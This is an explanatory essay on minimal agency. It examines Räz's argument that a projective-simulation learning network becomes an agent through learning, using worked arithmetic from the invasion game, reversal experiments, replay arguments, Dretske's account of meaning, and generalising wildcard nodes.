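# Minimal agency: when a simple learning system counts as an agent, and whether generalisation matters

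## The question and the toy system used to study it

In philosophy, an agent is something that can act, and agency is the exercise of that ability. Adult humans are uncontroversially agents. The doubtful cases are systems so simple that their whole workings would fit on a sheet of paper. A coin-flipping device produces heads or tails. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets cold. A small learning network picks its responses at random at first and, with practice, comes to pick mostly those that earned a reward before. All three produce outputs, and the question is which of them, if any, acts.

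The question is about minimal agency, the least demanding kind, which requires no consciousness, language or explicit reasons. Of the three systems, the learning network most deserves a close look. In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) uses such a network, taken from artificial intelligence research, to argue that nothing can be an agent without having learned. Judging that argument, or any rival to it, requires knowing exactly what the network does, and the arithmetic is short enough to follow by hand.

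### Minimal agency and its more demanding relatives

In a very broad sense of the word "agent", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, anything that has an effect on something else is an agent. Acid is an agent because it acts on metal, and the moon is one because it acts on the tides. The coin-flipper and the coin are both agents in this sense too.

Philosophers of action have usually meant something far narrower. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose writings of 1957 and 1963 set the terms of the modern debate, explained action in terms of intentional action. Suppose a woman turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is something she did, because the same event was intentional under another description: she meant to turn on the light. On this view, acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason, where the agent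 has a goal and some idea of how to reach it. Davidson's work also laid the ground for what became the standard causal theory, which holds that a movement is an intentional action if the agent's desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. The condition "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like one Davidson imagined, in which a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so badly that his grip slips. His desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally.

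Rational agency, in the sense Anscombe and Davidson stressed, requires an agent to have beliefs and goals and to be able to reason from them about what to do. People also make plans that bind them for years, and Harry Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents in caring about which of their own motives move them. Moral responsibility is a further question. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, counts an agent as responsible for an action if praise, blame or punishment would be appropriate, and asks whether an agent built on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) could ever meet that condition. This question presupposes that such a system is an agent. So showing that the small network is a minimal agent would not show that it reasons, or that anyone could fairly blame it for a mistake.

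One reason to study so thin a kind of agency is that the thicker kinds make a poor starting point. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who begin from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of anything more elementary. For example, some philosophers regard a bacterium as an agent although it has no mental representation of any goal. By the standard theory, it cannot perform an intentional action, because it has no desires or beliefs to cause one. This may mean that the theory is too demanding or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that it describes only one central kind of agency and is compatible with more basic kinds. The second conclusion requires giving up less, because it keeps Davidson's account for people and allows a separate inquiry into simpler kinds of agency.

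If a genuine agent lacks some feature, that feature is not necessary for agency, so we would learn more about what agency requires from the simplest genuine agent than from any number of complicated ones. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, therefore defines the topic as the most basic distinction between things that are agents and things that are not. Humans plan, collaborate, feel emotions and reflect on their motives, but to Butlin none of this seems essential to agency.

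Even a low threshold for agency excludes some systems. Butlin excludes glaciers because, although they interact with their surroundings for thousands of years, there is nothing they are supposed to achieve. A heart is supposed to do something, and can do it well or badly, but it is not an agent either. The thermostat is more contentious. It has an internal state that varies with the temperature and switches on the heating, and Butlin finds it unappealing to call this agency. On the instrumentalist view that Daniel Dennett defends, ascribing agency is appropriate where it helps to predict behaviour, so the answer is less obvious.

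The reason for studying an artificial system instead of an animal is practical. Animals take time to learn, and most of that learning can't be observed directly. In a small network, one can read every number after every round and see what changed. Räz concedes that some findings may be artefacts of the network's simplicity.

### The invasion game

Briegel and De las Cuevas (2013), two physicists at Innsbruck, devised both the network and the game in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*. The game takes place along a wall with evenly spaced doors, where an attacker and a defender face each other at one door. The attacker shows an arrow before moving one door to the left or right and trying to get through. The defender then also moves one door left or right, and moves faster, so a correct guess always blocks the attack. The defender earns a reward only for a block.

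In the basic form of the game, a right arrow always means that the attacker will move right, and a left arrow that it will move left. A human player would see this immediately, but the defender in the model can at first only tell the two arrows apart. An arrow's shape gives it no hint about the correct response, and the pairing could have been the reverse. Briegel and De las Cuevas remark that the signal could also be an abstract symbol, or the way the attacker turns before disappearing, provided its meaning stays constant for longer than the defender needs to learn it. They compare the game to experiments that train fruit flies in a flight simulator to avoid certain objects in view.

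### How the network works

Projective simulation (PS) is a learning model in which an input starts a random walk through a network of nodes, and the walk ends when it reaches an output node. Briegel and De las Cuevas call the nodes "clips" and think of them as small pieces of remembered experience. The model's name comes from their larger goal of a system that replays and recombines these pieces before it acts. The simplest version, called basic PS, does very little of this because it has no nodes between input and output, so every walk is a single hop. Räz takes basic PS as a first candidate for agency.

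Briegel and De las Cuevas call the inputs "percepts", the outputs "actions" and the whole system an "agent". Butlin notes that machine learning researchers routinely apply "agent" to anything that undergoes reinforcement learning. This usage is harmless in engineering, but it doesn't establish that these systems are agents. Räz prefers the term "outputs", to leave open whether any of them are actions.

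For the invasion game, the model needs two inputs (left arrow, right arrow) and two outputs (move left, move right). A link runs from each input to each output, for four links in total. Each link has a connection weight, a number that determines how likely the walk is to take that link. All four weights start at 1.

When an arrow appears, the walk begins at the node for that arrow and takes one of its two links. The probability of an output is the weight of its link divided by the sum of the weights of all links that leave the same input. If *h* stands for a weight, then for a right arrow:

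probability of moving right = *h*(right arrow, move right) ÷ [*h*(right arrow, move right) + *h*(right arrow, move left)]

With every weight at 1 this comes to 1/2. The untrained model picks its moves as a fair coin would.

After the move comes the reward, and with it a change in the weights. The update rule takes its cleanest form in Mautner, Makmal and colleagues (2018), in *Projective simulation for classical learning agents*, a longer study of the same model. It has two parts:

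- for the link just used: new weight = *h* − γ(*h* − 1) + λ
- for every other link: new weight = *h* − γ(*h* − 1)

Here λ is the reward, which in the simplest game is 1 for a block and 0 for a miss, and γ is the damping parameter, which is between 0 and 1. Damping pulls each weight back towards its starting value of 1, and pulls harder the further the weight has risen.

The rule does not punish wrong moves. A wrong move adds nothing to the weight of its link, and the model improves only because making a right move raises the probability of making it again. No weight ever drops below 1, so the wrong move keeps some small probability however long the training lasts. Both groups of physicists stress that this rule is one choice among many and that PS would work with others.

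### A worked example

When damping is zero, the rule adds 1 to a link's weight whenever that link has just produced a block, and changes nothing else.

The attacker shows a right arrow for the first time. Both weights are 1, so the chance of the right move is 1/2. Suppose the defender happens to move right and blocks. The weight of that link becomes 2, the other stays at 1, and at the next right arrow the chance of the right move is 2/3. Another block raises the weight to 3 and the chance to 3/4. After *k* rewarded responses to this arrow the weight is 1 + *k*, and the chance of the right move is

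(1 + *k*) ÷ (2 + *k*)

After nine rewarded responses this is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

The number *k* counts blocks, not rounds, because a miss leaves the weights unchanged. How long nine blocks take depends on luck. The chance of success after *k* blocks is (1 + *k*)/(2 + *k*), so the next block takes an average of (2 + *k*)/(1 + *k*) showings of the arrow. The first nine blocks therefore take a little under twelve showings on average, of which nearly three are misses. If left and right arrows are equally common, that is about 24 rounds. Misses quickly become rare but never stop entirely. On average, there are only seven or eight misses on the way to a thousand blocks against one arrow.

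Learning about one arrow does not help the model with the other, because the two pairs of links are not connected. A defender that has made nine blocks in response to right arrows but has never seen a left arrow still has a chance of exactly 1/2 of blocking when the first left arrow appears. More elaborate versions of PS add wildcard nodes, each of which stands for all inputs that share some feature, but the basic model has none and cannot generalise.

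Individual defenders also differ. One that guesses right twice at the start has a 3/4 chance of doing so at the third showing, while one that guesses wrong twice still has a 1/2 chance. Researchers therefore usually train many copies and plot the share that succeed in each round. Mautner and colleagues use at least 10,000 copies for most of their curves. With 10,000 copies, an efficiency of 0.85 in a given round means that 8,500 blocked the attacker. The early part of the curve can be calculated from the learning rule. Over the first three showings of the same arrow, the average chance of a block rises from 1/2 to 7/12 to 47/72, or from 50 to 58 to 65 per cent. The curve climbs smoothly, although each defender's own chance rises in jumps and only after it succeeds.

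### What damping changes

Mautner and colleagues describe damping as forgetting and typically set γ at around 0.02. Räz rightly warns that "forgetting" is a metaphor here, since damping only shrinks a number. The defender with nine successful blocks has a weight of 10 for the right move. If no right arrow appears for a while, the excess over 1 shrinks by 2 per cent each round and halves after about 34 rounds. The weight is then roughly 5.5, and the chance of the right move has fallen from 91 to about 85 per cent.

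Damping therefore puts a ceiling on success. In the long run the weight of a correct link settles where the rewards add, on average, as much as the damping removes. Mautner and colleagues give an approximate equation for this balance. For two arrows that appear in turn, two possible moves and a reward of 1, it reads

*h* − 1 = (1 − γ)²(*h* − 1) + (1 − γ) × *h*/(*h* + 1)

The first term on the right is the part of the old excess that remains after two rounds of damping. The second is the average reward, reduced slightly by one round of damping. With γ at 0.02, the equation gives a weight of just under 25 and a success rate of about 96 per cent. Stronger damping lowers both. At γ = 0.1, the weight settles near 5 and the success rate near 83 per cent, though the approximation becomes less accurate as γ grows. Without damping, the weight has no upper limit and the success rate approaches 100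 per cent.

As long as the arrows keep their meaning, damping only hurts performance. The physicists include it to keep the weights finite and to let the model adjust if the arrows change their meaning.

### Two systems for comparison

It is hard to judge directly whether the trained network acts. Räz thinks clear negative cases are easier to judge, and so compares the network with two other systems that play the same game. These systems correspond fairly well to the coin-flipper and the thermostat.

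The random model has the same inputs, outputs and links as the basic PS model, and the same even chances at the start, but it has no learning rule, so it always chooses at random. Briegel and De las Cuevas obtain it from their model by setting the reward to zero, so that blocking an attack does not change the weights. Its chance of blocking an attack is one half in every round.

The hard-wired model has no random element and does not learn. Its designer knows what the arrows mean and has fixed the correct output for each, so a right arrow always produces a move to the right and a left arrow a move to the left. The model blocks every attack from the first round, so learning could not improve its results in this game.

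| | Chance of a block at the first showing of an arrow | After nine correct responses to that arrow | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Basic PS model, no damping | 1/2 | 10/11 | approaches 1 |
| Hard-wired model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learner at first behaves like the random model and ends up behaving almost like the hard-wired one. After *k* rewarded responses to an arrow, the chance that the next *m* responses to it are all correct is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *k* + *m*). A defender with 999 blocks against right arrows has a chance of 1000/1100, again 10/11, of getting through the next hundred without a mistake. Someone who watched only those hundred rounds would probably see no difference between the trained network and the hard-wired one.

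A high success rate in this game is therefore a bad test of agency, unless one considers the hard-wired model the best agent of the three. Räz accepts only the learner as a candidate for agency, based on where each system got its probabilities.

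## The view that a system becomes an agent by learning

Räz holds that somewhere in the course of training the outputs of the basic PS model become actions, though very rudimentary ones, and that no system could get that far without learning. His argument has three premises:

1. An agent must have control over what it does.
2. A system controls an output only if the mechanism that produces the output belongs to the system.
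3. A mechanism comes to belong to a system only through learning.

If all three are true, only something that has learned can be an agent. But a system might learn and still fail to be an agent for some other reason. Räz himself says that the basic PS model falls well short of full agency.

The argument has had little public scrutiny. Räz posted it as a draft preprint in a philosophy of science archive on 9 March 2016 and has not revised it there. There seems to be no journal version and no published reply. Its premises are older, though, and critics of similar views have raised objections that also apply to this one.

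### Control and ownership

Räz takes the first premise for granted. He takes control to mean that an action is "up to" the agent. This is vague, but a lack of control is usually easy to recognise because someone or something else has control instead. For example, a puppet's wave is up to the puppeteer, not the puppet.

For the second premise, Räz draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 made this kind of ownership part of a theory of moral responsibility. Räz requires only that an agent own the mechanism that leads from input to output. It need not own any reasons for acting, since the PS model contains no representation of reasons or intentions. But this makes it harder to say what ownership is. A small network can't endorse the way it makes decisions or take responsibility for it, as a person can, so its owning a mechanism can hardly mean more than that the mechanism has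 the right kind of origin.

The third premise is that the right origin is learning. Fischer and Ravizza had already held that ownership depends on history, and had noted how much learning matters when children become responsible. Räz extends the idea to agency itself. In his view, a newborn child is not yet an agent and becomes one "by pushing the world, and by noting how the world pushes back". Any reasons she later has for what she does are her own because she found out for herself what works.

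Learning in this sense requires at least that past experience affects present behaviour. Räz does not think this is enough, because a designer could fix in advance how a device responds to every possible past. He also distinguishes learning from success, since someone may ignore what she has learned, and the hard-wired model succeeds without having learned anything.

I would put most of the weight on the third premise, and it is also the one with the least direct support.

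Räz supports this view mainly by elimination, arguing that if neither a designer nor chance accounts for a mechanism, and the system acquired it by interacting with the world, the mechanism has no better owner than the system. This argument depends on considering all the alternatives, but it leaves out evolution, which produces animals' inborn behaviour.

### Where the probabilities come from

The designer of the invasion game chooses the possible inputs, the possible outputs, the links between them and the starting weights. In the first round, a random generator determines the rest. Räz concludes that the first output is not an action, because the system itself contributes nothing to it.

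Training changes the weights but not the structure. The new weights depend on which moves blocked the attacker, so they are neither random nor chosen by the designer. Räz suggests that we can regard the new probabilities as simple "reasons", and as the model's own. On this basis he is prepared to call the later outputs actions.

The shift from designed to learned weights is gradual, and one way to measure it is by the share that experience supplied. Without damping, the two links that leave an arrow start with a total weight of 2, set by the designer, and gain 1 for each rewarded response. After *k* rewarded responses, the learned share is therefore *k*/(2 + *k*). It is zero at the start, one third after one block and about 82 per cent after nine. Räz sets no threshold and speaks only of the first few rounds. The share also depends on rewards, not on time, so about one defender in a thousand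 will fail to block its first ten right arrows and still have the weights for them that the designer set.

Neither comparison system begins this process. The hard-wired model's mechanism remains its designer's, however well it plays, and the random model remains a random generator. Räz thinks we hesitate to call the trained network an agent because it is so simple. Greater complexity could in principle remove that doubt, but no amount of extra wiring would give the hard-wired model a mechanism of its own.

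He concedes that the designer keeps a good deal of control even over the learner. The links are fixed, the learning rule never changes, and anyone who reads the rule and knows what the arrows mean can predict which two links will grow during training. The designer did not set the final weights directly, but started a process with a predictable result, like someone who releases a ball at the top of a slope.

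Räz responds by looking at harder tasks. In one, the grid world, a PS model must cross a maze of 46 open cells to a goal at least 14 moves away, and it earns a reward only on arrival. An extra rule, the "glow mechanism", spreads this reward over the moves that led there. Each link starts to glow when the walk uses it, the glow fades at a constant rate, and links that are brighter when the reward arrives get a larger share. With practice, the average route shrinks from several hundred moves to around 15. Nobody gave the model the path, and Räz takes this as a clearer case of a solution that belongs to the learner.

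The example supports his view less than it seems to. The designer still has to choose how fast the glow fades, and the model's performance depends heavily on that choice. Räz reports that a rate of 0.07 works best, while at a rate of zero the model needs more than 800 moves even after 100 trials, because every step of its initial wandering earned the same reward. A designer who doesn't know the path has less control over the result than one who does, but that doesn't mean the system has more control.

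The thesis also implies that whether a system is an agent can depend on its speed. The basic model needs about 100 rounds to reach its best performance. Räz imagines a system that would give the same outputs but takes 300 times as long over each one, in surroundings that keep changing and never return to an earlier state. Because the situation has changed by the time the system responds, it cannot learn there, and by Räz's thesis this means it cannot act there either. He compares this to a classroom in which the teacher rewards only the first pupil to answer, so the slower ones learn nothing. Agency then depends partly on a system's surroundings, which is surprising if agency is supposed to be a matter of what the system is like. It is less surprising if we distinguish having the capacity to act from having the chance to use it, and Räz does speak of a system that is "at least potentially"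 an agent.

### When the arrows change their meaning

In a game with fixed rules, the hard-wired model always does at least as well as the learner. Briegel and De las Cuevas ran a version in which the rules change. They trained 1,000 simulated defenders at each of several levels of damping and, at round 250, reversed the arrows' meaning, so that a right arrow signalled a move to the left.

Räz describes one of the resulting curves, in which the success rate falls from above 90 per cent just before the change to below 10 per cent just after it, far worse than guessing. It then climbs back to its old level. The hard-wired model has a perfect success rate until the change, then drops to zero and stays there. The random model blocks half the attacks throughout.

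The learning rule explains both the fall and the recovery. At the moment of inversion, the link that used to be right is heavy and the link that has become right still has a weight of about 1. The better a defender has learned the old meaning, the lower it falls. How quickly it recovers depends on damping, as one can work out from the rule and from the approximate equation for long-run weights:

| Damping (γ) | Success just before the inversion | Success just after | Time for the old link's excess weight to halve |
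|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 99% | under 1% | never |
| 0.02 | about 96% | about 4% | 34 rounds |
| 0.1 | about 83% | about 17% | under 7 rounds |

Without damping, a typical defender has a weight of about 121 on each of its two well-used links after 250 rounds. When the meaning of the arrows changes, these weights stay the same because the rule contains no punishment. The defender then takes an average of 122 showings of an arrow to block once, and around 770 to get its chance of blocking back to one half. Strong damping makes recovery much faster. Briegel and De las Cuevas describe a trade-off between how fast a defender adapts and how much success it can achieve. The best amount of damping depends on how often the arrows change meaning.

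The experiment shows that learning is useful in a changing world, but usefulness was not one of the premises of the argument about agency. Räz also describes an improved hard-wired model that switches its move after a miss. It copes with the inversion just as well, but he still denies that it is an agent.

The experiment is more helpful on the question of ownership, because it shows that a defender's behaviour can be its own even when it fails. Just after the inversion, the trained defender does worse than a coin, yet its weights are due only to its own past. In one way, these errors are more its own than the ones it made before. When an undamped defender misses in round 249, it uses a link that still has the weight of 1 its designer gave it, whereas a miss in round 251 comes from a link that experience has built up to 121.

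Damping also means that a system can forget what it has learned. If right arrows stop appearing for several hundred rounds while the game goes on, the system will respond to the next one at random again. If learning gave the system ownership of its response to right arrows, forgetting has removed that ownership, and Räz's account seems to imply that a system can lose its agency piece by piece.

### The agency dilemma and the replay argument

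After nine blocks, a defender has a 10/11 chance of answering a right arrow correctly. If it then moves right, its weights made that move likely, but the same weights could have produced the opposite move. If the final outcome was due to chance, it is unclear why the move should count as the defender's.

Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller took up this problem in 2015, and Räz adopts their strategy. Briegel and Müller begin with everyday claims that an agent did something, such as "The cat pushed the book off the table." The agency dilemma, as they call it, threatens all such claims. Either the world is deterministic, so that only one future is possible at any time, or it is not, and in both cases there is an argument that nothing is ever really due to the cat.

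Peter van Inwagen supplied both arguments in the debate about free will. According to his 1983 consequence argument, if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. Neither is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

In his replay argument about indeterminism, from 2000, God returns the world *n* times to the moment just before an action and lets it run again. If the action was undetermined, it occurs in some number *n*⁺ of the runs and not in the others. As the replays go on, the ratio *n*⁺/*n* settles near some number, which is the action's objective chance. Each run then looks like a lottery draw with those odds, and the result of a lottery is not up to the ticket holder.

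A researcher can actually run this test on the toy system by saving the defender's weights, showing the defender the same arrow 1,100 times with a fresh random number each time, and restoring the weights after every move. About 1,000 of the moves will be right and 100 wrong. Rolling a weighted die 1,100 times could give the same ratio.

Räz observes that the basic PS model is neither fully determined, like the hard-wired model, nor fully random. That alone does not answer van Inwagen, because the same is true of a die that lands on one side ten times in eleven, and such a die is not a candidate for agency.

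### Three replies

Briegel and Müller first reply that the ratio leaves out where the odds came from. The weights are traces of what the system did before and what resulted. They see this history as part of the system's identity, so an output that reflects it makes sense as the system's own, while the result of an arbitrary lottery does not. This does distinguish the defender, which got its bias from nine successful blocks, from the die, which got its bias from its manufacturer. The reply establishes that the tendency to move right belongs to the defender, but leaves open whether this particular move does.

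They also argue that van Inwagen's picture shrinks the agent to a point, because it treats the change from situation to action as one chance event. In projective simulation, a random walk passes through many pieces of stored experience. Each step is random, but it has a role in a memory that the system has built up. They grant that one can calculate the overall chance of an action by multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding the results. If an input leads to node A with a chance of 0.6 and to node B with a chance of 0.4, and these lead to a right move with chances of 0.9 and 0.5, the overall chance of a right move is 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. But they say that no process in the system corresponds to a single draw at 0.74, and that a description containing only this number leaves out the agent.

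Müller and Briegel (2016), in *Stochastic libertarianism*, likewise argue that the replay argument fails because it does not account for how a decision unfolds in time. McCall and Lowe, in *Indeterminist Free Will*, similarly defend undetermined action by locating the indeterminism more precisely within the process of deciding.

This reply is awkward for Räz, because the basic PS model has no such process. Its walk is one hop from input to output, which amounts to a single weighted draw. Briegel (2018), in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, also warns that a system with a randomised program is merely "the slave of a random program". He is reluctant to ascribe freedom to the sea slug *Aplysia*, which learns but whose actions remain simple reflexes. He looks for a memory that the animal can call up without moving at once. The basic PS model, like the slug, lacks such a memory.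 Räz can reply that he is concerned with minimal agency and not freedom, but he still can't use the many-step defence for a system that takes one step.

Briegel and Müller's remaining reply is that real agents are open systems, constantly affected by their surroundings. A cosmic ray might strike the agent in one replay and not in another, so they argue that the chances in a replay are not well defined unless we specify the state of the whole universe. They rightly do not want to rest their case on this alone. Van Inwagen can stipulate that the whole universe returns to the same state. The reply also doesn't apply to the invasion game, where a short list of numbers contains everything that affects the defender's next move, so the replay with 1,100 showings is well defined.

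### What the 2018 paper changes

Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, return to the same model but define its target, free agency, more carefully. They distinguish free agency from free will, which philosophers usually tie to moral praise and blame or to conscious deliberation. Free agency is a precondition of free will, and many animals have it. They argue that free agency is compatible with indeterminism and use the model to show how.

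They explain free agency through three ways in which someone on a bus might step on your toes. A person who stumbles after a push merely causes the pain. Someone who means to hurt you is open to moral blame. An absent-minded passenger falls between the two, because he did not intend the step but could have avoided it, and it was still something he did. We attribute free agency in this middle case.

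Their other example is a cat. If she sheds hair on the carpet, you brush her or change her diet, but if she sits on your keyboard, you try to teach her not to. In the second case you treat her as an individual that experiences the world and can adapt to feedback. Learning has a different role here than in Räz's argument, which concerns how a mechanism came about rather than what could still change it.

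The three toy systems also differ in how they can be corrected. If the arrows change, somebody has to rewire the hard-wired defender, while the PS defender needs only further rounds with the new rewards. The random model does not respond to either kind of feedback. But nothing suggests that the PS defender experiences anything, so it satisfies at most half of the description that fits the cat. Müller and Briegel exclude thermostats and say only that free agency may apply to future artefacts.

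Müller and Briegel also avoid defining agency in terms of control. Philosophers disagree about what kinds of control there are and which ones agency requires, and the usual examples involve moral judgement. Räz's first two premises depend on the notion of control. If Müller and Briegel are right to avoid it, he would need to explain what control is, and not only say that somebody else doesn't have it.

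### Owning the odds and owning the outcome

Even if Räz is right that the trained defender owns its probabilities, a single move also requires a random number to pick one link over the other. Learning did not produce that number, which would be just as random in a system with no history.

One might answer that the outcome belongs to whoever the odds belong to. This works better for some outcomes than for others. When an undamped defender with weights of 10 and 1 moves the right way, nine of the ten units behind the move come from its own successes. When it moves the wrong way, the link it takes still has the weight the designer gave it. Learning has made this error rarer, but it is possible only because of that starting weight and chance. So by Räz's own test, the defender's correct moves are largely its own, but its ordinary errors are not.

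*The Disutility of Indeterminism*, an October 2025 commentary on Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell's defence of free will, makes a more general argument against indeterminist accounts of freedom. It argues that a choice is mine to the extent that it can be traced to who I am, what I want and how I deliberated. If I could choose otherwise while all of these stayed the same, that ability "would separate me from my choice". On this view, chance itself adds nothing, and control emerges only where something constrains the underlying chance.

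The toy system bears this out to a surprising degree. Briegel and De las Cuevas describe a version with what they call reflection. Each link carries a tag that records whether its last use earned a reward. If the walk takes a link without a positive tag, the system does not move yet but starts the walk again, up to a fixed number of attempts *R*. If each attempt has a chance *p* of finding the right move, the overall chance is

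1 − (1 − *p*)^*R*

With *p* at 10/11 and two attempts, this is 120/121, so the chance of an error falls from 1 in 11 to 1 in 121. If either version has more control over its moves, it is surely the one with reflection. The improvement is that the result depends more on past experience and less on chance.

In the extreme case, a defender always takes the heavier link and chooses at random only when the two are equal. After its first block against an arrow, its response to that arrow involves no chance. Its weights still come from its own experience, so Räz has no reason to deny that it owns them. The replay argument no longer applies, because every replay has the same result. Ownership therefore doesn't require chance at the moment of output.

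However, this defender would do badly in the reversal experiment. After the inversion, it keeps taking the old link, which earns nothing. Damping pulls that link's weight towards 1 but never all the way, so the old link always stays heavier than the new one, and the defender never tries the new one. Its score stays at zero, like the hard-wired model's. The ordinary PS defender recovers only because it occasionally takes the link with the lower weight.

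Briegel and Müller are right that randomness helps a system learn, even if it makes any single move harder to control. But the randomness need not come from genuine indeterminism. They accept that a system using a computer's pseudo-random numbers, which a deterministic program generates, would behave much the same in most situations. Räz likewise notes that the model can run in a deterministic or an indeterministic world, and he wants his thesis not to depend on which kind we live in. That seems better, because the argument that learning makes a system an agent rests on where its weights came from, and indeterminism does not strengthen it.

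### Dretske's argument from meaning

Fred Dretske reached a similar conclusion about learning without appealing to control. In a 1999 essay on machines, plants and animals, he argued that a system acts only if its thoughts explain its movements through what those thoughts mean.

This is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because a signal can have a meaning that plays no part in its effects. If somebody shouts "Quiet!" and a sound-activated lamp comes on, the loudness of the shout explains the effect and the meaning is irrelevant. The same could be true of everything in our heads. In a 1990 passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, Dretske says the prevailing wisdom among materialists is that an internal state's physical properties move the muscles and its meaning explains nothing.

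Dretske's answer depends on distinguishing two questions. The first is why a movement happened just now, and the answer is the event that triggered it. The second is why the system's parts are connected so that this kind of event triggers this kind of movement. He argued that meaning can help answer the second question, but only if the system has learned.

One node becomes active when a right arrow appears. Because right arrows precede attacks on the right, the active node also indicates where the attacker is about to go. In the hard-wired model, this matters only because the designer knew it and connected the node accordingly. The explanation depends on what the designer understood, and the designer could have connected the node to anything. In a plant, natural selection takes the designer's place, and Dretske doesn't count that as agency either.

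In the PS model, the explanation lies in the system's own history. The link from the node to a right move grew stronger because moving right blocked the attacker when that node was active. Moving right worked because the node indicated an attack on the right. If it had indicated an attack on the left, the link to a left move would have grown instead. Briegel and De las Cuevas tested this claim in the reversal experiment. They changed only what the arrows indicate, and the learners' connections changed accordingly.

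The learning rule responds only to active links and rewards, which are plain physical facts, so a sceptic may object that meaning does not help to explain the weights. But rewards arrive regularly only because the node's activity correlates with what the attacker does next. If the node's meaning is just this correlation, then it does help to explain the weights. The network may not have enough meaning, though, if meaning requires more, such as the possibility of thinking that an attack is coming when it isn't. Dretske wanted genuine thought, and two input nodes provide little basis for it.

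Dretske's argument nevertheless strengthens the case for learning where Räz's is weakest. Räz has to show that the weights belong to the system even though the designer chose the rule that produced them. Dretske can accept that the rule is the designer's, because his point is that the designer did not need to know what the arrows mean. The system's own experience made that connection. The argument also covers mistakes, since a trained defender that moves the wrong way in round 251 does so because of what the arrow indicated in the previous 250 rounds.

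## The view that generalisation can decide whether a system is an agent

Räz and Dretske both look for agency in systems whose past has shaped their responses. The basic PS model learns about each input separately, so if an arrow's colour is part of the input, a thousand blocks in response to red arrows pointing right don't help the model respond to the first blue arrow pointing right. Generalisation would let it apply what it learned from the red arrows to the blue one. Räz argues that in one environment this ability decides whether a system is a candidate for agency.

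In *Projective simulation with generalization*, Melnikov, Makmal and colleagues (2015) devised both that environment and a PS model that can handle it. The peer-reviewed version appeared under the same title in *Scientific Reports* (Melnikov, Makmal and colleagues, 2017).

### Five marks of useful generalisation

A driver who comes to a traffic light of an unfamiliar shape still knows what to do, because only the colour matters. Melnikov and colleagues expect five things of a learning system that generalises this usefully:

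- It categorises, which means that it picks out a property several inputs share, such as being red.
- It classifies, so that a new red signal joins the group of red signals.
- It keeps to relevant groups. Red signals belong together, but square ones don't if shape makes no difference to the reward.
- It associates each relevant group with the correct output, such as stopping at red.
- It is flexible. A driver who follows arrow signs to the airport has to go by direction, and if a city began to use square lights for "stop" and round ones for "drive", she would have to give up going by colour.

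Classification is of little use to a system unless the categories help it act appropriately. A system could sort every traffic light by shape without error and still drive through red ones, because a light's shape doesn't indicate whether it is red.

### How wildcard nodes form

The generalising system keeps the basic model's random walk and learning rule and adds a procedure for creating nodes. When an input appears for the first time, the procedure compares it with every earlier input. If the two inputs share some features but differ in others, the system creates a wildcard node for the shared features, unless it already has one. If they share no features, the new node, which can be called a "catch-all node", stands for any input.

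Melnikov and colleagues illustrate this with traffic lights that show an arrow. The arrow is red or green and points left or right, and the possible outputs are to drive and to stop. The first four lights build the whole network:

| Step | Light shown | Wildcard nodes added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | green left arrow | none |
| 2 | green right arrow | any green light |
| 3 | red right arrow | any right arrow; catch-all |
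| 4 | red left arrow | any left arrow; any red light |

The third light adds two nodes because it has the same direction as the second light but nothing in common with the first. After the fourth light, only the weights change.

Every input links to each output and to each wildcard node that matches it. A green left arrow therefore has five links, to "drive", "stop", "any green light", "any left arrow" and the catch-all node. Each single-feature node links to both outputs and to the catch-all node, which links only to the outputs. A walk takes one to three hops, and a reward strengthens every link along its path.

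Suppose that all weights start at 1 and that a green left arrow sends the walk through "any green light" to "drive", which earns a reward of 1. The next light is a green right arrow, for which the system has never been rewarded. One walk in five goes to "any green light", where the chance of ending at "drive" is now 5/8 instead of 1/2. The chance across the other four links still averages 1/2, so the overall chance of driving is 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 52.5 per cent. In the basic model, it would have stayed at 50 per cent.

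The generalising model seems to learn more slowly than the basic one at the start, although Räz says that it learns faster even in a game with four inputs. One reward raises the basic model's chance of the right response to the same light from 1/2 to 2/3, but raises the generalising model's chance to 7/12 at most, because its walks are spread over more links. Averaged over all four lights and the possible paths of the rewarded walk, the chance of a right response after the first reward is about 54 per cent for the basic model and about 51 per cent for the generalising model. Some of what the generalising model learns is also wrong, since a reward for driving at a green left arrow can strengthen the link from "any left arrow" to "drive".

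Räz also describes the growth of new nodes as handing the design of the network over to the model. This overstates the model's role, because rewards play no part in the growth, and any system that has seen all four lights has the same five wildcard nodes, regardless of the order in which it saw them or how well it drove. Melnikov and colleagues themselves say that the structure of the network guarantees categorising and classifying. Only relevance, correct association and flexibility come from the learning rule, so only these three could belong to the system in the way that Räz's argument requires.

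### Four sets of rewards in a row

To test these three, Melnikov and colleagues trained 10,000 copies of the system on the traffic lights and changed the rewards after every 1,000 steps. In the first phase, the system earned the reward by stopping at red and driving at green. In the second, it had to stop at green and drive at red. In the third, colour no longer mattered, and the system had to drive at left arrows and stop at right ones. In the last phase, driving was always correct.

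The average reward fell at each change and recovered within the phase. The first change is the hardest because it makes everything the system has learned wrong, whereas the old responses still suit two of the four lights after each of the next two changes. In the network, the learned responses typically depend on links from the colour nodes to the outputs in the first two phases, and on links from the arrow nodes to the outputs in the third. Melnikov and colleagues point out that this description is idealised, because direct links from inputs to outputs are also rewarded and grow stronger.

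Recovery depends on damping, as it did when the arrows in the invasion game changed meaning. The physicists set γ at 0.005, so a link's excess weight halves in about 138 steps. The system did slightly better in the last phase than in the others because every wildcard node then leads to the right output. The most useful link can also earn a reward at every step, which leaves damping less time to weaken it.

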